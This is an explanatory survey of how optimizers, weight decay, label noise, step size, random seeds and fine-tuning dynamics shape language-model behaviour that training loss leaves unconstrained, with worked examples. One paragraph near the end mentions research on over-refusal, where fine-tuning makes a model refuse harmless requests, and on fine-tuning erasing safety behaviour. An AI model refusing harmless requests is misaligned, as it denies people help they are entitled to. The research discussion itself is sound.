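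The influence of the start fades very slowly at this rate. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0) has the label +1 and training again starts at (0.1, 0.3, 2). At t = 1,000,000, where t is the step size times the number of steps, the weights are about (7.15, 7.35, 2). The third weight still equals 19 percent of the vector's length, and it would take until about t = 10¹²² to fall to 1 percent. Because training never changes this weight, the score for the input (0, 0, 1) stays at exactly 2. In the limit, the direction of the weights no longer depends on the start, but behavior that relies on untouched weights can survive unchanged.

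### Sign descent and Adam

Developers rarely train large language models with plain gradient descent. Most have used Adam or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first by the square root of the second, plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without the averaging and the constant, Adam becomes sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient.

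Sign descent leaves z at 2 in the running example because the gradient for z is exactly zero. But if the training example has inputs (1, 1, 0.1), sign descent moves z to about 2.19, as far as it moves x and y, while gradient descent moves z only to about 2.02. Sign descent therefore moves a weight that barely affects the training predictions much further from its starting value than gradient descent does.

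In classification, sign descent maximizes the margin among weights with a given largest absolute value, while gradient descent maximizes it among weights with a given Euclidean length. For a single example with inputs (2, 1) and label +1, the direction of the weights approaches (1, 1) under sign descent and (2, 1) under gradient descent. Both directions classify the example correctly, but for the new inputs (1, −1.5), (1, 1) gives a negative score and (2, 1) a positive one.

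Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extend this result to sign descent with momentum, to Adam, and to networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their parameters. They assume that the step size shrinks, that the direction of the parameters converges, and that the limit classifies every example correctly. For these networks, they prove only that the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, so it may not have the largest margin overall.

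The result for Adam also leaves out the stability constant. With the constant included, Adam eventually behaves like gradient descent, because the gradients become much smaller than the constant as the loss approaches zero. Gronich and Vardi argue that leaving it out is more realistic because the constant is normally negligible throughout training. They also cite work showing that processing the data in batches can change which margin Adam favors.

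### Muon

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions. Muon averages the gradients and then sets all the nonzero singular values of the result to about 1, so the weights change about equally fast in directions where the averaged gradient is strong and where it is weak. Without averaging, and with exact arithmetic, its step lowers the loss fastest among all steps with a given spectral norm (largest singular value).

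Muon can move a weight that doesn't affect the loss. Suppose the loss depends only on the sum of three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix. The gradient is then a multiple of the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0). After Muon sets its singular values to 1, the rows are about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.89, −0.45). The unused fourth entry moves as far as the first, in the opposite direction, although its gradient is zero. Gradient descent and Adam without weight decay would leave that entry unchanged.

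Gronich and Vardi prove, under the same assumptions as for Adam, that exact Muon favors a large margin relative to the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) report in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon with weight decay implicitly solves a problem that limits the spectral norm of the weight matrices.

However, real implementations only approximate the exact step. They divide the gradient by its length plus a constant, usually 10⁻⁷, and apply a polynomial five times to bring the singular values close to 1. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, prove that with sufficiently small constant steps this version ends at the same maximum-margin separator as gradient descent, for linear models on separable data. Once the gradient is far smaller than the constant, each update is nearly proportional to the gradient itself.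 They illustrate the possibilities with one training example, a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1:

| Method | Ratio of the two diagonal weights in the limit |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2 |
| Exact Muon | 1 |
| Muon with a fixed positive constant | 2 |
| Muon without the constant, cubic polynomial | between 1 and 2 |
| Muon without the constant, usual polynomial, five rounds | between 0.56 and 0.75 |

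The theorem describes very late training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a smaller constant delayed the switch to gradient descent's direction. The gradients of a large language model are unlikely to fall far below 10⁻⁷, so both limits may fail to describe the model a developer gets from ordinary training.

### The same training loss with different behavior

Some experiments show large differences between models that fit their training data equally well. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) trained a linear network to map the numbers 1 to 4 to four fixed vectors. The network had seven input domains, each with its own way of representing the numbers, and seven output domains. All data passed through a shared 64 × 64 layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of input and output domain.

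Stochastic gradient descent and a simplified Muon (an exact version without momentum) both fitted those 14 combinations perfectly. On the other 35, the network trained with gradient descent still gave the correct vectors, while the one trained with simplified Muon did poorly. The shared layer had a rank of about 4 in the gradient descent network, matching the four numbers, and a much higher effective rank in the Muon network. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the strongest pattern first and adds others one at a time, so it tends to find structure that many examples share. Simplified Muon learns all patterns at the same speed, and in this task it memorized each combination separately.

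Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference with full Muon in a two-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer learned to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. When trained with gradient descent, it handled the unseen step −2 nearly as well as the trained step 2, but when trained with Muon it didn't.

Learning simple patterns first can also be a disadvantage. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that Adam outperformed stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks where a misleading feature, such as the background of a bird photograph, predicts the label in training but not always in testing. The paper also proves, for a small network and an idealized dataset, that gradient descent learns a straight boundary between the classes, while sign descent learns a bent boundary that is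 closer to the best possible one.

In another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, each image of a handwritten digit contained an extra pixel whose position revealed the answer. Gradient descent was more accurate than Muon on images without the pixel if the training pixel had been faint, and less accurate if it had been bright. So the better optimizer depended on whether the useful feature or the misleading one was stronger.

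### Whether optimizers change language models

Pascanu and colleagues use differences like these to argue that developers should design optimizers for the kind of solution they produce. A network's architecture determines which functions it can represent, but the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. Pascanu and colleagues accept that a different encoding of the weights could have the same effect as a different optimizer, but note that a developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model can change the optimizer more easily than the architecture. They respond to the objection that models should learn from data without built-in preferences by arguing that every training method already has some, so developers may as well choose them deliberately.

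Their own experiments are small. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a digit recognition task in turn, using stochastic gradient descent, AdamW or Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. Networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three tasks at the end, mainly because they forgot less of the earlier ones. But the researchers used test error to decide when to stop training on each task, so the networks may not have had equal training loss.

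The strongest evidence against a large effect in language models comes from *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained models of 124 million to 4.5 billion parameters on the same web text with six optimizers, including Adam and Muon, and compared the models' losses on many separate batches of new text from the same source. After 2,000 steps, all the other optimizers scored above 0.95 on a measure of agreement with Adam, where 1 means that the losses differ only by a constant. After 10,000 steps, Muon's loss was about 0.07 lower than Adam's on nearly every batch. The same passages were easy or hard whichever optimizer was used, although the models' parameters and internal representations differed substantially.

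This agreement was strongest on the kind of text used in training. It was weaker on scientific papers and computer code, and did not clearly emerge on random text. The loss depends only on the probability a model assigns to the word that actually comes next, so two models with equal losses can still assign different probabilities to the other words. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a related result for a path of models between one trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon. On familiar text, the loss along the path was never much above a weighted average of the losses at the two ends. On unfamiliar text, part of the path had a lower loss than that average.

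Larger differences can appear after fine-tuning. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained GPT-2, a small language model, with either AdamW or Muon and then fine-tuned it on mathematics, instructions or code. Among models with the same loss on the new task, those fine-tuned with their pretraining optimizer forgot least, as measured by loss on the original text. Stochastic gradient descent caused much more forgetting than the pretraining optimizer did, even though in theory it favors solutions near its starting point on least-squares problems. Models whose parameters are close in Euclidean distance therefore need not behave similarly.

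*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) also reports that forgetting depended strongly on the fine-tuning optimizer. It started every run from the same AdamW-pretrained model and compared the runs at equal fine-tuning loss. But *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) found no systematic difference in forgetting between Muon and AdamW in models with 1.2 billion parameters and in Qwen3 models, even though the two optimizers changed the weights very differently. The stable rank of the weight changes, a rough count of the directions involved, was 359 to 656 with Muon and 5 to 19 with AdamW.

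The pretraining optimizer can also affect how well a model fine-tunes. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) compared Muon and AdamW in nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. When they tuned each optimizer for the lowest pretraining loss, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. But with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models had a better tradeoff between learning the new task and keeping old knowledge. On one mathematics dataset, this began at 320 training tokens (pieces of text) per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. Because the pretraining losses were unequal, the experiment doesn't isolate a choice among equally optimal solutions, but it does show that a model with lower pretraining loss can lose more of its earlier abilities during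 fine-tuning.

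## What moves parameters the loss does not constrain

Gradient descent on least squares never moves a weight that has no effect on the training predictions, but such a weight can still move in ordinary training. Developers usually shrink all the weights a little at every step, and in nonlinear models, noise and large steps can move the weights from one optimal solution to another.

### Weight decay pulls toward zero

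Weight decay, the shrinkage that AdamW adds to Adam, multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. If the loss doesn't depend on a weight, nothing opposes this shrinkage, and after t steps the weight is (1 − ηλ)ᵗ times its starting value. Applied to z in the running example, which starts at 2, two plausible settings give:

| Step size | Decay | Steps | Share left | Final z |
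|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 5% | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 10,000 | 99% | 1.98 |

The first row resembles a long pretraining run, and the second resembles a short fine-tuning run. If the step size falls steadily to zero over the run, as in many schedules, the first run leaves about 22 percent instead of 5 percent.

Weight decay pulls weights toward zero, not toward their pretrained values. If a weight that is unused in the current training supports an ability from pretraining, long training with weight decay will gradually erase that ability, whereas a penalty toward the pretrained weights would not. Zero is the lower limit of z in the running example, but most weights can be positive or negative, so zero is not an extreme value for them.

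Weight decay also changes the split between x and y. Their difference shrinks at the same rate as z, and gradient descent with a decay of 0.1 eventually reaches about (0.476, 0.476, 0) from any start. There, x and y sum to 0.95, so the decay also moves the solution slightly away from the optimum.

With Adam, the effect of weight decay depends on where it is applied. AdamW applies it separately from the gradient update, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*. If a penalty on squared weights is added to the loss instead, the penalty supplies the only gradient for z, and Adam divides that gradient by a measure of its recent size. As a result, z moves by nearly the full step size at each update, however weak the penalty. With a step size of 0.0003 and Adam's usual settings, z would fall from 2 to below 0.1 within about 10,000 steps, while AdamW with a decay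 of 0.1 would leave it at 1.48 after the same number of steps.

### Noise moves weights along a curve of solutions

Consider a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b, and must output 1 for the input 1. Its loss is

½(ab − 1)²,

which is zero everywhere on the curve ab = 1. The gradient, (ab − 1) · (b, a), is also zero there, so gradient descent that starts at (2, 0.5) stays at (2, 0.5).

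The solutions on this curve differ in sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss at a point. The loss is constant along the curve, so the sharpness is the curvature across it, a² + b². This is 2 at (1, 1), 4.25 at (2, 0.5) and about 16 at (4, 0.25). Researchers call a solution with low sharpness a flat minimum. This is different from a flat direction, which every solution on the curve has.

Now suppose that at each step the program replaces the target 1 with 1 + ε, where ε is randomly σ or −σ. This is label noise. Let r = ab − 1 − ε be the error against the noisy target. One step changes a to a − ηrb and b to b − ηra. When we square both and subtract, the terms containing 2ηrab cancel, leaving

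a_new² − b_new² = (1 − η²r²)(a² − b²).

The noise keeps r from settling at zero, so the gap between a² and b² keeps shrinking, while the ordinary gradient keeps pulling ab back toward 1. Together they move the weights along the curve to its flattest point, where a and b are equal in magnitude. With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, and leaving out the jitter around the curve, the path from (2, 0.5) is approximately:

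| Noisy steps | a | b | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 4.25 |
| 10,000 | 1.37 | 0.73 | 2.42 |
| 20,000 | 1.13 | 0.88 | 2.06 |
| 40,000 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 2.00 |

The same noise would not move z in the running example, because changing the target never gives z a gradient. The drift occurs only in models where the effect of one weight depends on another.

All the points on the curve give the same function, so the drift doesn't change this small model's predictions. In a larger network, the parameter a might also feed an output that training doesn't measure. If that output were equal to a, it would fall from 2 to about 1 while the training predictions stayed correct on average.

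Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*. Stochastic gradient descent with label noise behaves as if the loss contained an extra penalty on sharpness, with weight ησ²/B, where B is the number of examples in each batch. For small steps the penalty is a quarter of the sum of the curvatures, which in the example is (a² + b²)/4. The theorem assumes a smooth model that starts close to a solution with zero loss. It guarantees that training comes near a point where the gradient of the penalized loss is zero, which need not be the flattest solution.

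The noise has to persist after the model fits its data. Random batches alone don't provide such noise, because every example's gradient is zero at zero loss. Damian and colleagues point out that ordinary stochastic gradient descent therefore stays at any zero-loss solution where it starts. Language models are less likely to get stuck this way. The same words can have several continuations in the training text, so some examples still have nonzero gradients even at the lowest possible loss.

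Noise-driven drift is slow. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, explain that training reaches the set of solutions in roughly 1/η steps and then moves along it over roughly 1/η² steps. For a fine-tuning run with η = 0.00001, 1/η² is 10 billion steps, far more than any such run takes. The constants depend on the model and the noise, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the drift matters more in pretraining than in short fine-tuning runs.

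Li and colleagues also proved that Adam drifts under label noise, but toward a different kind of flatness. Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along each weight, while stochastic gradient descent reduces the sum of the curvatures. In the example, Adam's measure is |a| + |b|, which is also smallest at a = b = 1. In other models the two measures favor different solutions. Adam recovered sparse solutions from less data than stochastic gradient descent in one family of models, but had no advantage in another, where the right solution was a low-rank matrix.

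### Noise can also favor sharper solutions

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) argues that stochastic gradient descent moves toward solutions where the gradient fluctuates least. Many researchers have concluded that it moves toward flat minima, but the paper argues that the solutions with the least fluctuation are the flattest only if the label noise is equally strong in all outputs.

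Their formula for linear networks applies, for example, to a two-layer network that must copy two independent inputs of variance 1 to two outputs. The smallest possible sharpness, measured here as the sum of the curvatures, is 8, and training reaches it if both outputs are equally noisy. If the noise in one output is ten times as large as in the other, training ends at a sharpness of about 18.7, although flatter solutions with the same loss exist. This happens because large second-layer weights for the quiet output add little fluctuation and allow smaller first-layer weights, which reduce the fluctuation from the noisy output.

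Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in nonlinear networks, including transformers. In one experiment, the drift toward sharper solutions stopped when they switched to using the full dataset for every step, which indicates that noise caused the drift.

It is also unclear how much flatness matters. In *On Regularization of Gradient Descent, Layer Imbalance and Flat Minima*, Ginsburg (2020) notes the objection that a flat and a sharp minimum can represent the same function, as they do on the curve ab = 1. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) say that experiments have found flatter solutions doing better on new data in some settings and worse in others.

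### Large steps rule out sharp solutions

A finite step size has a similar effect without any noise. With ε = 0, each step still multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(ab − 1)², so the gap shrinks as long as some error remains. *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) shows that infinitesimal steps preserve the gap exactly and that larger steps reduce it more. The gap normally doesn't reach zero, because the error disappears first.

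The effect is stronger when a solution is too sharp for the step size. As on least squares, the error near the curve grows if the sharpness exceeds 2/η. With η = 0.5 the limit is 4, and gradient descent that starts close to (2, 0.5) cannot settle there. It can settle only where the larger weight is at most about 1.93. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (2021) proves that with a large enough step size, gradient descent moves from an unbalanced solution to a more balanced one, however close it starts to the first. *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* (2022) reports that if the step size is slightly too large for even the flattest solution, the method ends up alternating between two points where a = b.

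Large steps also strengthen the effect of label noise. In the penalty that Damian and colleagues derived, the pull away from curvature s is 1/(1 − ηs/2) times as strong as in the small-step formula. With η = 0.4, this factor is 6.7 at (2, 0.5) and 1.7 at (1, 1).

In real networks, sharpness often rises during training until it is near the limit and then hovers there, which researchers call the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues measured a related quantity in OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters: 2 divided by the largest step along the current update that would not raise the loss. This measure fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of it as the developers lowered the step size, which raised the limit. Pretraining therefore didn't drift steadily toward flatter solutions.

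They then trained the pretrained model on mixtures of mathematics and general web text. Accuracy on mathematics problems was usually highest with large steps and little web text. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, held up best when the steps were small enough not to raise the loss on the original pretraining text. Small steps thus preserved abilities that the mathematics examples didn't cover, but usually led to lower accuracy on mathematics.

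### Random seeds and behavior outside the test set

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can reach different solutions. The seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, and it determines the initial values of any new weights and the order of the training examples.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times from the same pretrained weights. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. Only the initial weights of a small output layer and the order of the examples differed between runs. The researchers then tested all 100 models on sentence pairs that share their words but differ in structure. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Their accuracies, in percent, included:

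| Test | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 83.6 | 84 | 84.8 |
| Subject and object swapped | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Phrase such as "behind the manager" added | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Passive sentences | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The ordinary test showed almost none of these differences. However, the seed didn't affect every behavior the test left out. Every run failed on passive sentences, so in that case the data and the pretrained model led all the runs to the same mistake.

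McCoy and colleagues suggested that the loss has many equally good minima and that chance determines which one a run reaches. Later work supports this. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a finding that models that handled word order well and models that handled it badly lie in separate basins of the loss. The difference therefore arose because the seed sent runs into different basins, not because they drifted slowly within one.

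D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the problem extends well beyond one language task. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary images and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. They also pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a sentence-similarity task, the correlation between the models' gender associations and actual employment statistics ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, with little relation to accuracy. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed mattered.

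Some apparent variation comes from small test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a paraphrase task. For the smaller model, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between runs. Sampling error of this size can't explain a range from 0 to 66 percent.

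### Seed variation in recent language models

BERT is small and old by current standards, and newer results are more mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the next-word predictions of models pretrained with different seeds. The predictions became similar early in training, then moved apart. They slowly became similar again in larger models, but not in the smallest ones. The models agreed less on rare words than on common ones.

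*PolyPythias* (2025), a study of 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 to 410 million parameters, found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outlier runs. But *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Substantial differences remained even among runs that used the same data order and differed only in their initial weights.

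An average over many tasks can hide differences between seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) repeated a standard pretraining run with three seeds and got average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. On a separate test of grammar, the same three models differed by 1.6 points. This difference was large enough that whether an extra stage of training on artificial data helped or hurt grammar depended on the seed.

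## Why unmentioned behavior can change when unused parameters do not

Fine-tuning can change a model's answer to a question that no training example mentions, even if every parameter the examples don't use keeps its value. The answer usually also depends on parameters that the examples do use, and training changes those. To predict whether a behavior will change, we have to compare how the parameters affect that behavior with how they affect the outputs on the training examples.

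### The kernel between two inputs

Let f(a) be a model's output for the input a, and let ∇f(a) be the list of rates at which that output changes with each parameter. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of these gradients:

K(a, b) = ∇f(a) · ∇f(b).

A gradient descent step on a training input b with target y moves the parameters by η(y − f(b)) ∇f(b). To first order, this changes the output for a by η(y − f(b)) K(a, b), where the kernel K(a, b) is the inner product of ∇f(a) and ∇f(b). The output for a does not change if the kernel is zero, and moves in the same direction as the output for b if it is positive.

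For a linearized model and squared error, the total change in the parameters is a combination of the training gradients, as it was on least squares, with one coefficient cᵢ for each example. The output for a therefore changes by K(a, X)c, where K(a, X) lists the kernels between a and the training inputs. On the training inputs themselves, the change has to remove the initial errors, which means that K(X, X)c = y − f₀(X), where f₀ is the model before training. If the training gradients are independent, we can solve for c and get

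f∞(a) − f₀(a) = K(a, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

The behavior at a stays at its default exactly when this product is zero.

In the least-squares form of the running example, the gradient for an input is the input itself. The only training input is (1, 1, 0), with an initial error of 0.6 and a kernel of 2 with itself. Each prediction therefore changes by 0.6/2 = 0.3 times its kernel with (1, 1, 0):

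| Input | Kernel with (1, 1, 0) | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Knowing which weights changed is not enough to tell which predictions changed. The prediction for (1, −1, 0) is x − y, so it stays the same when x and y both rise by 0.3. The prediction for (0, 1, 1) is y + z, so it rises by 0.3 even though z stays at 2.

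With several training examples, a behavior can also stay the same by coincidence. Suppose we add the training input (0, 0, 1) with the target 1.4, so that z has to fall by 0.6. The input (1, 1, 1) has a nonzero kernel with both examples, but the new example lowers its prediction by 0.6 and the other raises it by the same amount. The prediction therefore stays at 2.4, though it would have changed if the new example had a different target.

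Neural networks usually contain parameters that affect every output. The simplest is a bias, a constant that the model adds to each prediction. If the running example had a bias that started at 0, training on (1, 1, 0) alone would raise x, y and the bias by 0.2 each. The prediction for (0, 0, 1) would go from 2 to 2.2, even though z wouldn't change.

### Whether the formula describes language models

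In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the kernel description on 14 language tasks. Fine-tuning often matched the description when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which is close to what the models had done in pretraining. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that the same work bounded the difference between the kernels of full fine-tuning and LoRA. Where that difference is small, the two methods spread the effects of training to other inputs in much the same way.

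*Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) estimates how much each training example contributes to a prediction, using kernel regression in place of fine-tuning to save compute. Its version of the formula, K(a, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y, omits the pretrained model's initial outputs. When an input's kernel with every training example is zero, the formula gives 0 instead of the pretrained answer, so it is unsuitable for studying what fine-tuning preserves.

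### One training step on a language model

A language model produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyzed how a training step on one response changes the probabilities of others. For a single token, their decomposition is

change in log π(· | x′) ≈ −η A(x′) K(x′, x) G(x, y),

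where x is the training prompt, y is the token that training teaches, x′ is the prompt whose answers we want to track, and π is the model's distribution over tokens. The three factors are easiest to read from right to left:

- G is the gap between the model's current probabilities for x and the target, which is 1 for y and 0 for everything else.
- K is the kernel again, now a table with an entry for each pair of logits.
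- A subtracts the probability-weighted average from the changes, which keeps the total probability at 1.

The formula ignores terms of order η². For longer responses, it sums over the tokens.

Because of A, responses affect one another even when they share no parameters. In the running example, the starting policy gives the two good responses probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 and the bad one 0.6. If each response has its own logit, a training step of size 0.1 on the first good response changes the logits by 0.09, −0.03 and −0.06. The probabilities become about 0.113, 0.302 and 0.585. The second good response becomes slightly more likely even though its logit fell, because the bad response's logit fell further.

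Between different prompts, the kernel matters most. Ren (2025) illustrates the kernel's effect with handwritten digits in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work. A training step on an image of a 4 changed the model's predictions for a 9 more than its predictions for a 0, which looks less like a 4.

### How fine-tuning changed other responses

The main experiment fine-tuned language models on 5,000 prompts, each with a response that people had preferred. The prompts came from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback, two datasets that also contain a rejected response for each prompt. The models were four from the Pythia family, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two from the Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. For 500 of the training prompts, the researchers tracked the log-probabilities of 14 types of response, nearly all of which training had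 never paired with that prompt. The typical patterns were:

| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| The response in the training data | Rises throughout |
| A rephrased version of it | Rises, then falls |
| The preferred response to another training prompt | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| Ungrammatical text, such as shuffled words | Falls throughout |

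Ren explains these curves by two opposing effects. Learning a response also raises the probability of similar responses through the kernel. But probabilities must add up to 1, so the same step pushes the probability of everything else down. Early in training, the first effect is stronger for rephrasings. As the model becomes confident in the training response, the gap G shrinks and the first effect weakens, so the rephrasings start to fall. Shuffled text is too different from the training response to be raised much at any point.

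The early rise also occurs for responses that people had rejected, so fine-tuning on good answers alone can temporarily make bad answers more likely if the model's gradients for the two are similar.

The steady rise in the probability of answers that belong to other prompts is more worrying. Training on the correct answer to the current prompt makes such an answer more likely, and so does training on the prompt where it belongs. Ren and Sutherland hypothesize that this could explain some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases from the answer to another. The experiment measured the probabilities of prepared responses, not how often the models produced them.

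All the probes also used prompts from the training set, so the experiment is better evidence about competing answers to familiar prompts than about answers to unrelated ones. Predicting changes over a longer run also requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), which applies the decomposition to models that process both images and text, cites evidence for this from Ren and Sutherland's work. It also proves that the one-step influence is symmetric, so if raising the log-probability of one answer would disturb another, an equivalent step on the second would disturb the first equally.

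*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the decomposition to study over-refusal, a side effect in which a model refuses harmless requests. It covers only the first token of each response to keep the analysis manageable. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also have the opposite side effect, in which a model loses safety behavior.

### What happens when training pushes a response down

Some methods also lower the probability of unwanted responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, trains on pairs of responses and increases the model's preference for the better one in each pair. When the probability of a response falls, the probability it loses must go to other responses.

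In the three-response example, a step of size 0.1 that lowers the first response's probability changes the three probabilities from 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 to about 0.088, 0.298 and 0.614. The second response also becomes less likely, although the step didn't target it, and the third, the bad response, becomes more likely because it was already the most likely. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove that, in a simplified model with fixed features, the probability of the penalized response always falls and that of the most likely other response always rises. The effect is stronger when the penalized response was already improbable.

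This could explain why even the preferred responses become less likely during long DPO training. In one experiment, Ren fine-tuned a model on preferred responses for ten epochs (passes through the data) and then switched to DPO at the same learning rate. Most responses, including shuffled text that resembled neither response in any preference pair, then lost probability much faster than under continued fine-tuning.

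The one-step argument is incomplete because the squeezing cancels if training raises one token and lowers another by equal amounts after exactly the same text. Ren argues that the two responses in a pair soon diverge, so their later tokens follow different text and the cancellation weakens. In a small simulation with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, paired updates still concentrated the probability on a few tokens. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing to errors that grow quickly in directions where the loss curves sharply, and reports that an optimizer that penalizes curvature reduces the squeezing.

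### When some features move and others stay behind

Leaving part of a model at its pretrained values can also do harm. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) studied networks whose earlier layers compute features, which are internal numbers that describe the input, and whose final layer, called the head, combines them. Developers who adapt an image classifier to a new task often attach a new head with random weights. They can then train the whole network or only the head. Training only the head while the features stay frozen is called linear probing.

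Consider a network with a single feature, B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, which the head multiplies by v. Suppose pretraining has found B₁ = B₂ = 1, v starts at 0, and the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 2. Linear probing trains only v and sets it to 2, which also gives the correct output for (0, 1). If gradient descent with very small steps instead trains all three parameters, v and B₁ rise together until their product is 2, at v ≈ 1.25 and B₁ ≈ 1.60. B₂ stays at 1 because x₂ is 0 in the training input, so the output for (0, 1) is only 1.25. Because B₁ grew, v fits the training input without reaching 2, the value still required for (0, 1).

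Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. For linear networks with good pretrained features and a randomly initialized head, they prove that the error on inputs outside the span of the training data stays above a positive bound throughout full fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't solve the problem. They propose training the head first and then the whole network. In the example, v would already be 2 when training of B₁ began, so the training error would be zero and B₁ wouldn't change.

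They tested this on image classifiers with ten distribution shifts, in which the test images differ systematically from the training images. In one, the models trained on sketches and then had to recognize photographs, clip art and paintings. Average accuracies, in percent, were:

| Method | Images like those in training | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probing | 82.9 | 66.2 |
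| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The two exceptions were datasets built to imitate the original training data. Choosing when to stop training by accuracy on the shifted images, which a developer normally can't do, raised full fine-tuning's accuracy to only 61.3 percent, compared with 67.1 percent for linear probing.

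The measurements of the features support the theory less clearly. On a dataset of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar kinds of images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of the shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less, and they did not stay at their pretrained values. Deep networks share too many parameters across images for the clean separation in the linear model to hold. When probing came before fine-tuning, both distances were about 0.001.

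### What later work found about feature distortion

Kumar and colleagues' ranking of the methods is now mainly of historical interest, because it depends on the model and the data. They noted that full fine-tuning won when they started from weaker pretrained features. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of fine-tuning a vision transformer pretrained on 14 million images. It used DomainNet, a collection of sketches, photographs and other images that Kumar and colleagues had also used. Accuracy on unfamiliar image styles closely followed accuracy on the training style, with no tradeoff between them. Kumar and colleagues had found a tradeoff in their averages but not on DomainNet, where linear probing did better on both familiar and unfamiliar styles.

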